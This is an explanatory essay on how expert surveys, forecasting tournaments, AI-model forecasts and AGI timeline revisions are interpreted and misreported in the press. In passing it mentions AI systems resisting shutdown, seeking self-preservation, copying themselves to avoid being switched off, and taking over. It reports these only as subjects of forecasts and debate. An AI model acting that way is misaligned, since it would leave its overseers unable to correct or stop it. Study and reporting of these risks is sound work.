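Other surveys asked similar people different questions. In 2019, researchers who had published at the same two conferences gave extremely bad outcomes a median probability of 2%. In a 2022 survey of people who work on language processing, 36% agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Of 216 computer science professors in a 2023 survey, 72% were somewhat or extremely optimistic about where "we will land with AI in the end". These results don't contradict one another, since a professor can be optimistic about AI and still think that a catastrophe is plausible. But a reporter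 who cited only one of them could describe experts as calm, divided or optimistic, depending on the survey.

Field (2025) looked for the reasons behind such differences in a small survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* He emailed 1,090 people, most of them NeurIPS authors, and asked how far they agreed with nine statements. The answers from the 111 who replied formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that catastrophic risks were overstated and that anyone could turn off a misbehaving system. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent tended to think that advanced systems would develop drives to preserve themselves and gain control.

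Many people didn't fit neatly into either cluster, though. 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. These views are compatible, and because the percentages add up to 120%, at least 20% of the sample must have agreed with both.

Field also found that the least concerned people knew least about AI safety research. One of the ideas he asked about was instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced AI systems will tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as self-preservation, whatever their final goals are. His summary says that only 21% of the experts had heard of it, but his detailed results imply that at least 37% knew a little about it, so one of the figures must be wrong.

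Field takes the pattern as a reason to teach the basic concepts more widely. Learning about the arguments may well make people more worried, but people who find the danger implausible also have less reason to read about it. His sample makes it harder to distinguish these explanations, because it included no more than about ten safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship programme he belonged to.

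For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues at MIT and the University of Queensland consulted 272 experts in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. The experts estimated the probability of a catastrophe from each of 24 kinds of risk over the next five years, assuming that nobody took additional precautions. The average estimate was more than 10% for 18 of the 24. The highest was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design.

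These numbers are far higher than those from ESPAI, and the deadline is much closer, but a catastrophe in this study could be much smaller. For example, it could be more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilization-scale damage to something like democracy or privacy. Hurricane Katrina caused more than $100 billion in damage. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equally severe. They also say that their figures summarize beliefs, not real-world frequencies, and that small changes to the definitions could move some risks above or below 10%.

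The University of Queensland (2026) press release left out most of this and said that the experts saw "at least a 10 per cent probability of catastrophic outcomes from AI". It combined 18 separate results into one figure and did not define a catastrophe near it. The statement is true, but 10% is much too low as an overall figure. The chance of at least one catastrophe can't be lower than the chance of the most likely one, which was 21.5%. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a probability of exactly 10%, the overall chance would be 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸). But the risks overlap a great deal, so the panel's answers don't give a single total.

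MIT's business school summarized the study under the heading "Catastrophic risks from AI are far above standard tolerability thresholds", as if the panel had measured the risks. An article in the trade publication IDM, *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, did better. It defined catastrophe in its second sentence and made clear that the experts had put the chance above 10% for 18 of 24 separate categories. It also mentioned the XPT's estimate of about 3% for extinction by AI this century, and readers who had noticed the definition could see why that number was so much lower.

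### Counting opinions and estimating risks

Grace and colleagues note that the average of many poor guesses can be quite accurate. That works only if people make different mistakes. AI researchers read the same papers, hear the same public warnings and answer on the same percentage scale, so they may make the same ones. The "1 in X" result suggests how large a shared error could be. Surveying ten times as many researchers would measure their average opinion more precisely, but it wouldn't correct a shared error.

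A survey can still correct false claims about researchers' opinions. Grace writes that people have often assumed nobody working in AI worries about existential risk, and that this would be a strong reason for reassurance if true. The survey answers show that it is false. They also give some support to Coxon, since AI Impacts found medians of at least 5% among respondents in both industry and academia. But Coxon had said that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and none of the ESPAI questions covered a period that short.

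Grace advises readers to treat the figures as rough estimates, and thinks more dedicated analysis is often a better response than acting on the exact numbers. Dietterich, who refused to take part, also wants more research that carefully assesses each risk and benefit.

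## Forecasting tournaments: superforecasters against AI experts

The researchers in Grace's surveys answered on their own, and nobody rewarded them for accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose researchers include Ezra Karger and Philip Tetlock, pays people to spend weeks on similar questions and to argue with those who disagree. It recruits both experts and superforecasters, so journalists can use its results to compare forecasts from people who know the subject with forecasts from people who have forecast other subjects well.

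### The 2022 tournament

The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022 and ended a month before the release of ChatGPT. Its 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, disease, climate or extinction in general. They first forecast alone. Next they discussed their forecasts in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, and then in teams that mixed the two. In the fourth and last stage, each mixed team read a summary of another team's arguments before making final forecasts.

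The institute could reward accuracy on short-range questions by waiting for the outcomes. It couldn't do that for extinction by 2100, so it tried two substitutes, which it describes in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. It offered bonuses to people who wrote persuasive reasons and who also predicted the other participants' forecasts well. These are the median forecasts for the period up to 2100, with AI specialists as the experts in the two AI rows:

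| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI causes a catastrophe (over 10% of humanity dies within five years) | 2.1% | 12% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |

The AI specialists' median estimate for extinction was about eight times the superforecasters', and their median for catastrophe was nearly six times as high. The superforecasters' extinction figure was 18% of their catastrophe figure, and the specialists' was 25%. Dividing one median by another is rough, but these ratios suggest that the two groups had fairly similar views of how often an AI catastrophe would go on to kill everyone, and disagreed mainly about how likely a catastrophe was.

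In percentage points, the two groups differed most on AI and least on nuclear war. Even for nuclear war, though, the experts' median probability of extinction was 0.55%, more than seven times the superforecasters' 0.074%. Participants who gave high numbers for AI also tended to give high numbers for engineered diseases and nuclear weapons. Some of the disagreement therefore has little to do with AI, and a reporter who attributes all of it to different views of the technology is probably reading too much into it.

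Few participants changed their minds, even though they could earn money by persuading others. Several suggested reasons in comments on the institute's announcement. One recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single forecast about pandemics, then waiting so long for feedback that they had to relearn everything from old notes. Another doubted that written comment threads suited such complicated subjects and had wanted to set up calls. A third wondered if putting people into teams of experts and superforecasters had made them stubborn. According to one commenter, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

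The experts who stayed were not a random sample of their fields. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, against 9% of the superforecasters. People who volunteer to debate the end of the world for months may also be unusually open to the idea. But most of ESPAI's respondents had no special interest in the subject, and their median on its any-cause question was 5%, higher than the XPT specialists' 3%. The two questions differed, so the comparison is loose, but it gives no sign that self-selection inflated the 3%. Asking for answers as percentages may have inflated it, as the institute's "1 in X" experiment with the public suggests.

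### What the two sides disagreed about

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with fewer people and more time, running an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree and what would change their minds. The institute's *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* covers 11 sceptics and 11 concerned participants. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The concerned participants were all domain experts, and the institute found them through the effective altruism community and staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study.

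The forecasters estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. An AI takeover that left most people alive and the economy running wouldn't count, so the question excluded some of what worries people like Christiano.

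Over eight weeks, the median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. The concerned group's median was still more than 160 times the sceptics', and many of the participants who changed their estimates gave reasons other than the arguments they had heard.

The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31, and each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so lack of effort probably doesn't explain their disagreement. It also doesn't seem to come from the sceptics thinking powerful AI was a long way off, since they gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically important fields by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%.

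The median date by which participants expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 among the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics. The two groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be for even an advanced AI to kill everybody, and how well society would respond.

The gap nearly closed when the institute asked about the next thousand years and counted large falls in population and very low well-being as well as extinction. The sceptics gave a median of 30% and the concerned group 40%. If the sceptics' 30% were spread evenly over the thousand years, between 2 and 3 percentage points would fall before 2100, and much of that would be outcomes milder than extinction. Many sceptics found even their own low forecasts for this century worryingly high. They are sceptics only relative to the concerned group,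 and a reporter who used the word without the thousand-year figure would give readers the wrong idea of their views.

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their estimates. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that the answer would on average narrow the 22.7-percentage-point gap by about 1.2 points, or roughly 5%. Economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities were weak cruxes, though reporters write about them far more often.

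The sceptics said that demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would persuade them more than theory would. The hacks that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 are evidence of this kind, though hacking a company does not show that a system could survive every attempt to switch it off.

These disagreements rested on different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group reasoned from the fact that many large animals died out after humans arrived, and expected a more intelligent AI to be similarly bad for us. They also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps than the sceptics did.

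Readers of the study argued about that last difference. One wrote that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that failing to persuade good forecasters is a strong sign that this argument is wrong too. Another thought the concerned group had no choice but to argue at length, because sceptics can point to a past without such disasters, while anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain it. A third noted that the concerned group didn't see its own case as a long chain, and thought instead that survival requires many things to go right. This matters for Growiec and Prettner's formula because each extra step lowers the probability of the outcome the chain leads to, and the two groups built their chains towards opposite outcomes.

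### The first results

By 2025 the institute knew the answers to 38 of the XPT's 172 questions. Its report, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, compares the groups' accuracy. Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the results AI systems achieved.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | AI experts |
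|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave each of the four results in the table between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the results had been independent, the probability of all four happening would have been roughly 0.2% by the experts' forecasts and 0.003% by the superforecasters', a ratio of about 65. But all four depended on the same rapid improvement in language models, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

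Later evidence points the same way. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts had also underestimated it, while the heads of AI companies had been a little too optimistic. The result favors Todd's own view, since he has argued since March 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, although he says his own forecasts were also too slow.

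Across all 38 questions, however, the experts had no advantage. The gap in accuracy between the best and worst groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from luck. Climate technology is part of the reason. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the experts had forecast 0.60 million and the superforecasters 0.32 million. The experts expected more change than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, and their forecasts were more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

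The typical participant in either group forecast less accurately than two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still didn't clearly beat the trend formula.

The institute sorted participants by the accuracy of their 2022 forecasts and found no link with their views on any long-term risk, including extinction. This is a weak test because it used only 38 questions. Many of them concerned things that hardly change in two or three years, so a cautious person could score well without any insight into AI. The test can't rule out a link, but it gives journalists no grounds for choosing one group's extinction estimate because of its record.

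These results give little support to either side's estimates of the risk. The superforecasters had earned their title on questions that mostly resolved within two years, and Tetlock had doubted that forecasting much further ahead would be useful. AI progress then surprised them badly. The AI experts predicted test scores better, but a person can foresee that models will soon win mathematics medals without knowing whether anyone will lose control of them. The questions of progress and risk are separate enough that the 2023 sceptics expected powerful AI this century about as confidently as the concerned group did, but still put the risk at 0.12%.

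The superforecasters' median also does not represent everyone with a good forecasting record. One commenter on the XPT named a few groups and individuals, including the forecasting team Samotsvety, who had done very well in another competition and gave higher estimates of AI risk than the typical superforecaster. The commenter acknowledged that this set is small and hand-picked. More XPT questions resolve in 2030.

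### The 2026 survey

In 2025, the institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a recurring survey of experts, superforecasters and the public. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports on the ninth wave, from May and June 2026, which included a question about catastrophe with the same threshold as the XPT's.

The experts answered under different assumptions about the speed of AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers in 2030, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The table compares their medians with the XPT's and includes the forecasts they gave without a scenario.

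| Who forecast a catastrophe caused by AI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | – | – | 2.1% |
| XPT AI specialists, 2022 | – | – | 12% |
| LEAP experts, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, no scenario | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| LEAP experts, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

A reporter could take 2%, 5% or 10% from this one survey and call it the experts' estimate for the century. The institute's summary says rapid progress makes a catastrophe roughly five times as likely. That ratio is right for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 it is more than twelve.

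LEAP's experts gave 5% when they were not given a scenario, less than half the XPT specialists' 12%, despite four years of unexpectedly fast progress. LEAP's panel includes economists, policy professionals, computer scientists and people in industry, many of whom would not have counted as AI specialists in 2022. This difference in membership could account for the whole drop, so it would be a mistake to report it as experts becoming less worried.

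It is harder to say whether superforecasters still give much lower numbers, because the institute's summary reports only the experts' medians for an AI catastrophe. For a smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050, superforecasters gave a higher probability (70%) than the experts (62%) or the public (35%). Superforecasters and experts both gave an even chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports few differences between the two groups in LEAP's first three waves, and where they did differ, the experts usually expected faster progress.

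So superforecasters don't simply think AI is harmless. Their forecasts may well still start to differ from the experts' at some death toll between 50 and 800 million, but these results don't show where.

The scenario forecasts also suggest that the superforecasters' early mistakes matter more than the 2023 study indicated. If the superforecasters were assuming slow progress in 2022, and rapid progress would raise their estimate fivefold, as it does for LEAP's experts, their 2.1% would become about 10%, close to the AI specialists' estimate at the time. I wouldn't rely on this calculation, because the specialists also underestimated progress and might raise their own estimate, and a few high test scores fall far short of the rapid scenario.

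### Forecasts made by AI systems

On 11 September 2026, three days after Hubinger's post, the institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard of forecasts made by AI models. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) describes the system. AIRO reports the median forecast of four of the most capable models, which at launch were GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. Every week, each model searches the web, reads what it finds and submits a probability with a short explanation.

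At launch, the models' median estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe, again defined as the death of a tenth of humanity, were 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The estimates for 2050 and 2100 were two to three times those of LEAP's experts, who had given 2% and 5% without a scenario. The models differed considerably, with Opus 5 giving 1.5% for 2050 and GPT-6 Astra giving 7.5%. Even the highest of these estimates is below Hubinger's, which was for a worse outcome and a nearer date.

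The case for listening to AI models rests on their record on ordinary questions. In July 2026, one model matched superforecasters on the institute's own test. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems in a summer competition on the forecasting site Metaculus, but by so little that chance could easily explain it. However, the XPT had already shown that skill at such questions reveals little about whose extinction estimate to believe, and this limitation also applies to models that match superforecasters. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) accepts that AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans at traditional questions, but thinks researchers need to find out how far this success carries over to less traditional ones, such as conditional forecasts.

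Counting models' estimates alongside people's may also count the same opinions twice, because models learn from text that people wrote, including published p(doom) estimates, and AIRO's models can look up more. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compares 241 models with the researchers who answered ESPAI's any-cause question in 2023. The models' median estimate was 10%, twice the researchers'. The middle 90% of estimates ranged from 3.5% to 15.8% among models and from 0% to 70% among researchers.

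The 241 models learned from much the same text, so their estimates are not independent. Their agreement may only show that 10% is a number people often write down, but a headline writer could easily present it as a consensus among machines.

### The tournaments in the press

When the XPT results came out in July 2023, The Economist called superforecasters "more optimistic" than AI experts, and the technology site Freethink said the two groups "disagree on the odds". Both phrases are accurate, but they leave out how large the odds are, that the forecasts were made before ChatGPT, and why readers might believe one group over the other. "More optimistic" also sounds more cheerful than the forecasts were. The median superforecaster gave a 9% chance that a catastrophe of any kind would kill over a tenth of humanity by 2100.

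Other reporters have quoted one group's estimate without mentioning that the two groups disagreed. IDM's article on the MIT risk panel gave the XPT's estimate of extinction by AI as about 3%, which was the median for AI specialists alone. A writer inclined to play down the risk could instead cite the superforecasters' median from the same tournament, 0.38%. A reporter could give both medians in one sentence: in 2022, before ChatGPT, AI specialists typically put the chance of extinction by AI this century at 3% and superforecasters at 0.4%. A second sentence could add that the superforecasters have since proved worse at predicting AI progress, and that nobody knows which group is better at predicting extinction.

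*Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, a nearly three-hour 80,000 Hours podcast interview, covers why the two groups differ and which one Karger trusts more.

Sometimes the mistake starts with the forecasters. LEAP's first report, in November 2025, stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. But the survey had asked what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each of three scenarios (slow, moderate and rapid progress) as the best match for what had happened.

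The answers to those two questions can be very different. One panellist might think there is a 23% chance that everyone will choose "rapid" and a 77% chance that nobody will, while another is sure that exactly 23% will choose it. Both might write 23%, but the first thinks there is a 23% chance that "rapid" will be the panel's verdict, and the second thinks there is no chance.

Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum, including titotal, pointed this out, and by early December the institute had changed the report. In the new version, which a commenter quotes under *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert expects that "23% of LEAP panelists will say" the rapid scenario fits best. The correction was prompt and accurate, but the new sentence is much harder to put in a headline. AIGazine, an AI news site, reported that experts were "putting 23% odds on rapid AI progress hitting by 2030", and readers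 cannot tell from that wording that the institute withdrew the claim.

The institute made another mistake when it launched AIRO. To show how widely forecasts vary, it wrote that Dario Amodei had estimated a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades, and compared this with the LEAP experts' estimates of 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. But when Amodei gave Axios the 25% figure, he set no deadline and did not mention extinction, so part of the difference comes from comparing different events.

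Harford was more careful with AIRO's own numbers. He told readers that AI systems had made the forecasts, that the event was AI killing "a billion-ish people", and that the chance was under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. The 2050 figure was 6% at launch, and the drop may only reflect a weekly update. He also gave the project's forecasts of smaller disasters, which people can check, as a reason to follow it.

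## AGI arrival dates and how their revision is reported

Any p(doom) estimate with a deadline depends partly on when AGI is expected to arrive, so people who start to expect AGI sooner may raise their estimate even if they think AGI is no more dangerous than before. Forecasters changed their AGI dates several times in 2025 and 2026, and reporters wrote stories about some of the changes.

### A date is one point on a wide distribution

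A forecaster who gives a date for AGI usually means a median, the year by which they think AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. The range of years around that median can be very wide. In January 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 90% chance by 2195.

A hypothetical forecaster starts with the same 10% and 90% points and, after a slightly disappointing year for AI, becomes a little less confident that superintelligence will come early.

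| Superintelligence by the end of | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 9% |
| 2030 | 32% | 28% |
| 2034 | 50% | 45% |
| 2037 | 56% | 50% |
| 2050 | 70% | 66% |
| 2195 | 90% | 90% |

The median moves from 2034 to 2037, although no probability in the table falls by more than six percentage points. The move is large because the forecaster originally gave each year from 2035 to 2037 only about a 2% chance of AGI arriving, so it takes three years to make up six lost points. If each year had a 12% chance, the same loss would move the median by six months.

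The most likely single year can also differ from the median. Before the change, this forecaster gave 2028, 2029 and 2030 about 7% each, and the years just after less than 5% each. They could name 2029 as the most likely year and 2034 as the median at the same time. A reporter who found 2029 in an old interview and 2034 in a new one might report a five-year delay, although the forecast had not changed.

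### The "delayed" disaster

*AI 2027*, published by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues in April 2025, is a detailed scenario of AI development with two endings, a "slowdown" and a "race". In the race ending, a superintelligence destroys humanity. Readers may understandably remember the year in the title, which the authors considered the most likely single year for AGI, but the authors' medians were later. Kokotajlo's median, given in a footnote, was 2028. The team considered moving the story back a year but decided that the rewriting would take too long and change little. In his launch post, *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander referred to "our 3-5 year timeline", which meant 2028 to 2030.

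In November 2025 the authors added a note to the website explaining the difference. Around the turn of the year they published a new forecasting model with later dates, and The Guardian ran the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The Irish Examiner used nearly the same headline, "AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity", and its article opened with the news that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". Further down, the article reported that the new forecast gave the early 2030s for AI that can code autonomously and 2034 for superintelligence, but did "not contain a guess for when AI may destroy humanity", the event the headline had described as delayed.

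Other headlines used similar verbs. TechCentral.ie's *AI expert pushes back deadline for arrival of superintelligent AI* (2026) called a forecast date a deadline. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus repeated his earlier description of the scenario as "a work of fiction, not a work of science". He also described Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, as angry at having been misled. Verbs like "postponed" imply that someone controls when the event will happen, when only the forecast has changed.

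The AI Futures Project replied in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that the news articles contained "substantial errors". Some reporters had implied that the authors were confident AGI would arrive in 2027. Several had compared the old most likely year with a new median, and several had attributed the default dates on the project's website to Kokotajlo, although they came from his colleague Eli Lifland's settings. The project admitted that the comparison was tricky because it hadn't prominently published its old medians or its new most likely year.

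A fairer comparison suggests that Kokotajlo's forecast slipped by a year or two, rather than the three or more years implied by the Examiner's "early 2030s, as opposed to 2027". In April 2025, his median for AGI was 2028. In January 2026, his median for an "Automated Coder" was late 2029, meaning an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The two milestones aren't identical, so the comparison is approximate.

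### "In 2027 After All"

By April 2026 Kokotajlo had moved his median for the Automated Coder earlier, to mid-2028, and the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) was subtitled "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting company that had expected slower progress from the start, observed that the *AI 2027* authors had drifted towards its own dates during 2025 and then "snapped back". In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead moved their dates slightly earlier again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

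The November revision was much larger. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. At that point, a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers working without AI. The update also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

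| Forecast made | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | Most likely year 2027; Kokotajlo's median 2028 |
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo's median late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo's median mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Kokotajlo: 50% before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | All the update's authors: likely in 2027 |

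Their main reason was a METR report on Anthropic's progress. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks on the study, looked at internal data and interviewed staff. It estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had gained about 29 points a year on an internal index of test scores, 1.9 times the earlier rate of about 15 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that by October 2026 AI itself was responsible for about 80% of the extra speed.

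Combining the two numbers gives 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72, and Lifland and colleagues use 1.7 as the speed-up due to AI. This result depends heavily on the first number, 1.9. When METR tried other assumptions about how hard the test questions were, it got values from 1.1 to 2.9, which would put the speed-up anywhere from a barely noticeable 1.08 to 2.5. Outsiders also can't check METR's claim that growth in computing power couldn't explain the change, because METR removed the evidence from the public version.

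Lifland and colleagues used several methods to convert the speed-up into a date, and got results from February 2027 to mid-2028. Several of the methods start from METR's estimate or from Anthropic's reports about itself, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers warned that they had published in a hurry and might have made modelling errors, though they thought these very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

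Reporters also treated this revision as a confession. 凤凰网's headline translates roughly as "Former OpenAI researcher changes his tune: super AI researcher may come next year". The article explained the range of METR's estimates, the missing evidence and the condition that nobody slows development. But the page's one-line summary gave the change in the forecast as five months, when the forecast had moved by a year or more. The five-month figure came from Lifland and colleagues' calculation that AI was speeding up research about five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*.

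The forecasting group Sentinel, which scans millions of news items a week for early signs of large catastrophes, changed its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. The trade publication Nextgov/FCW reported this under the headline "I was seriously wrong". Its sister publication Defense One used the same headline and added "Experts say superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as next year" (Croxton, 2026). Quoting "I was seriously wrong" makes a three-year revision sound like an admission of failure. In the imaginary example above, a three-year change required only a six-point change in belief, but nobody can tell from two dates whether Sentinel's change was that small.

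Editors could also have used "as soon as next year" in January, when Kokotajlo's forecast gave superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2027. Newspapers instead used the middle of his range and reported the forecast as a delay, while Defense One's editors used the early end of what experts thought possible for their November headline.

It is hard to say whether later dates get more attention than earlier ones. The January revision reached The Guardian, The Independent, The Washington Post and the Daily Mirror, and the November one reached specialist and technology outlets. This difference is weak evidence of a preference for reassuring news, because the January list comes from the project's own complaint about errors. A fair test would count stories about both revisions in the same newspapers and allow for Coxon's resignation, which had made the subject far more newsworthy by November.

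Several people who changed their dates that month were reacting to the same METR report. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a newsletter round-up, lists the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030, and Paul Christiano, who thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to 12 months. It also has a section on the many sceptics. A journalist who treated these revisions as separate pieces of evidence would count METR's report several times.

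The new dates made less impression outside this circle. In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, the blogger Alex Wennerberg (2026) thinks the forecasters are sincere but communicate badly. His example is the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who responded to the update by giving a "maybe 20%" chance that within a year misaligned AI would leave people dead, enslaved or caught up in the resulting disorder. Wennerberg complains that "paragraphs of dry qualifiers" buried the warning in both the update and Shlegeris's response. Those qualifiers include the condition about a slowdown, which readers need to understand the forecast.

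### What has to arrive

Larger panels give much later dates. In the 2023 ESPAI survey, the combined forecast of AI researchers gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. That was 13 years earlier than the 2060 date in the 2022 survey, and OpenAI had released ChatGPT between the two. The date for machines being able to take over every occupation moved 48 years, from 2164 to 2116. A reporter could therefore have written that researchers had brought full automation forward by either 13 or 48 years. The 2023 survey also gave a 10% chance of the first milestone by 2027, so even this panel's forecast could have supported an "as soon as 2027" headline.

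*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports when respondents to LEAP's eighth wave, held in April and May 2026, expected AGI under a strict definition. A commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Most LEAP panellists must also agree that it has done so. The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100 and, if it did, expected it in 2050. Superforecasters gave the same probability and, on the same condition, expected it in 2047.

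The experts' 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century, which they consider 80% likely. On that assumption, they give it a 50% chance of arriving before 2050 and a 75% chance before 2065. An overall chance of 50% requires a conditional chance of 62.5% (0.5 ÷ 0.8), which is halfway between those two figures, so the overall median is roughly 2057. This is an approximation because it combines the medians of different answers, but leaving out "if it happens this century" makes the experts' date about seven years too early.

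| Who forecast | What has to happen | Median |
|---|---|---|
| ESPAI, 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 |
| ESPAI, 2023 | Machines could take over every occupation | 2116 |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | AI succeeds at 80% of software tasks that take an expert eight hours | 2030 |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | AGI, strictly defined | 2050, if before 2100 |

The 2030 and 2050 dates both come from the same LEAP experts, so they can't reflect a disagreement between camps. Differences like these have made some people doubt the term AGI. In eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time*, Henry Papadatos, director of the French nonprofit SaferAI, argues that the term made sense when AI only played chess or Go, but that current systems are already general in "messy, incomplete ways".

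News reports often contrast the panels with company leaders, who may not define what they are predicting. Gizmodo contrasted LEAP's experts with Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, who says that superintelligence is "in sight". An expert who expects AGI in 2050 may well disagree with him, but "in sight" doesn't give a date to compare with that forecast.

Differing definitions explain only part of the gap between these forecasts. The LEAP experts' figures imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 (0.8 × 0.25). Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. LEAP's rules about cost, commercial release and the panel's agreement might delay its milestone by a few years, but hardly by enough to reconcile those numbers. Some of the gap may be due to timing, since the LEAP experts answered half a year before METR's report. The rest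 looks like a real disagreement about how fast AI will improve.

### How the forecasts for 2025 turned out

Some shorter-term AI forecasts can already be scored, unlike forecasts of AGI in 2050. At the end of 2024 the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, began collecting predictions for 2025 from 421 people. The research group Epoch AI analysed the results with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

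| End of 2025 | When asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
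| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The forecasters did well on two of the five tests and fairly well on two others, but underestimated Cybench by 20 points. They also underestimated revenue by almost half, partly because the survey gave them an outdated starting figure. The true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion, but even tripling that would have produced a forecast of only $19.2 billion.

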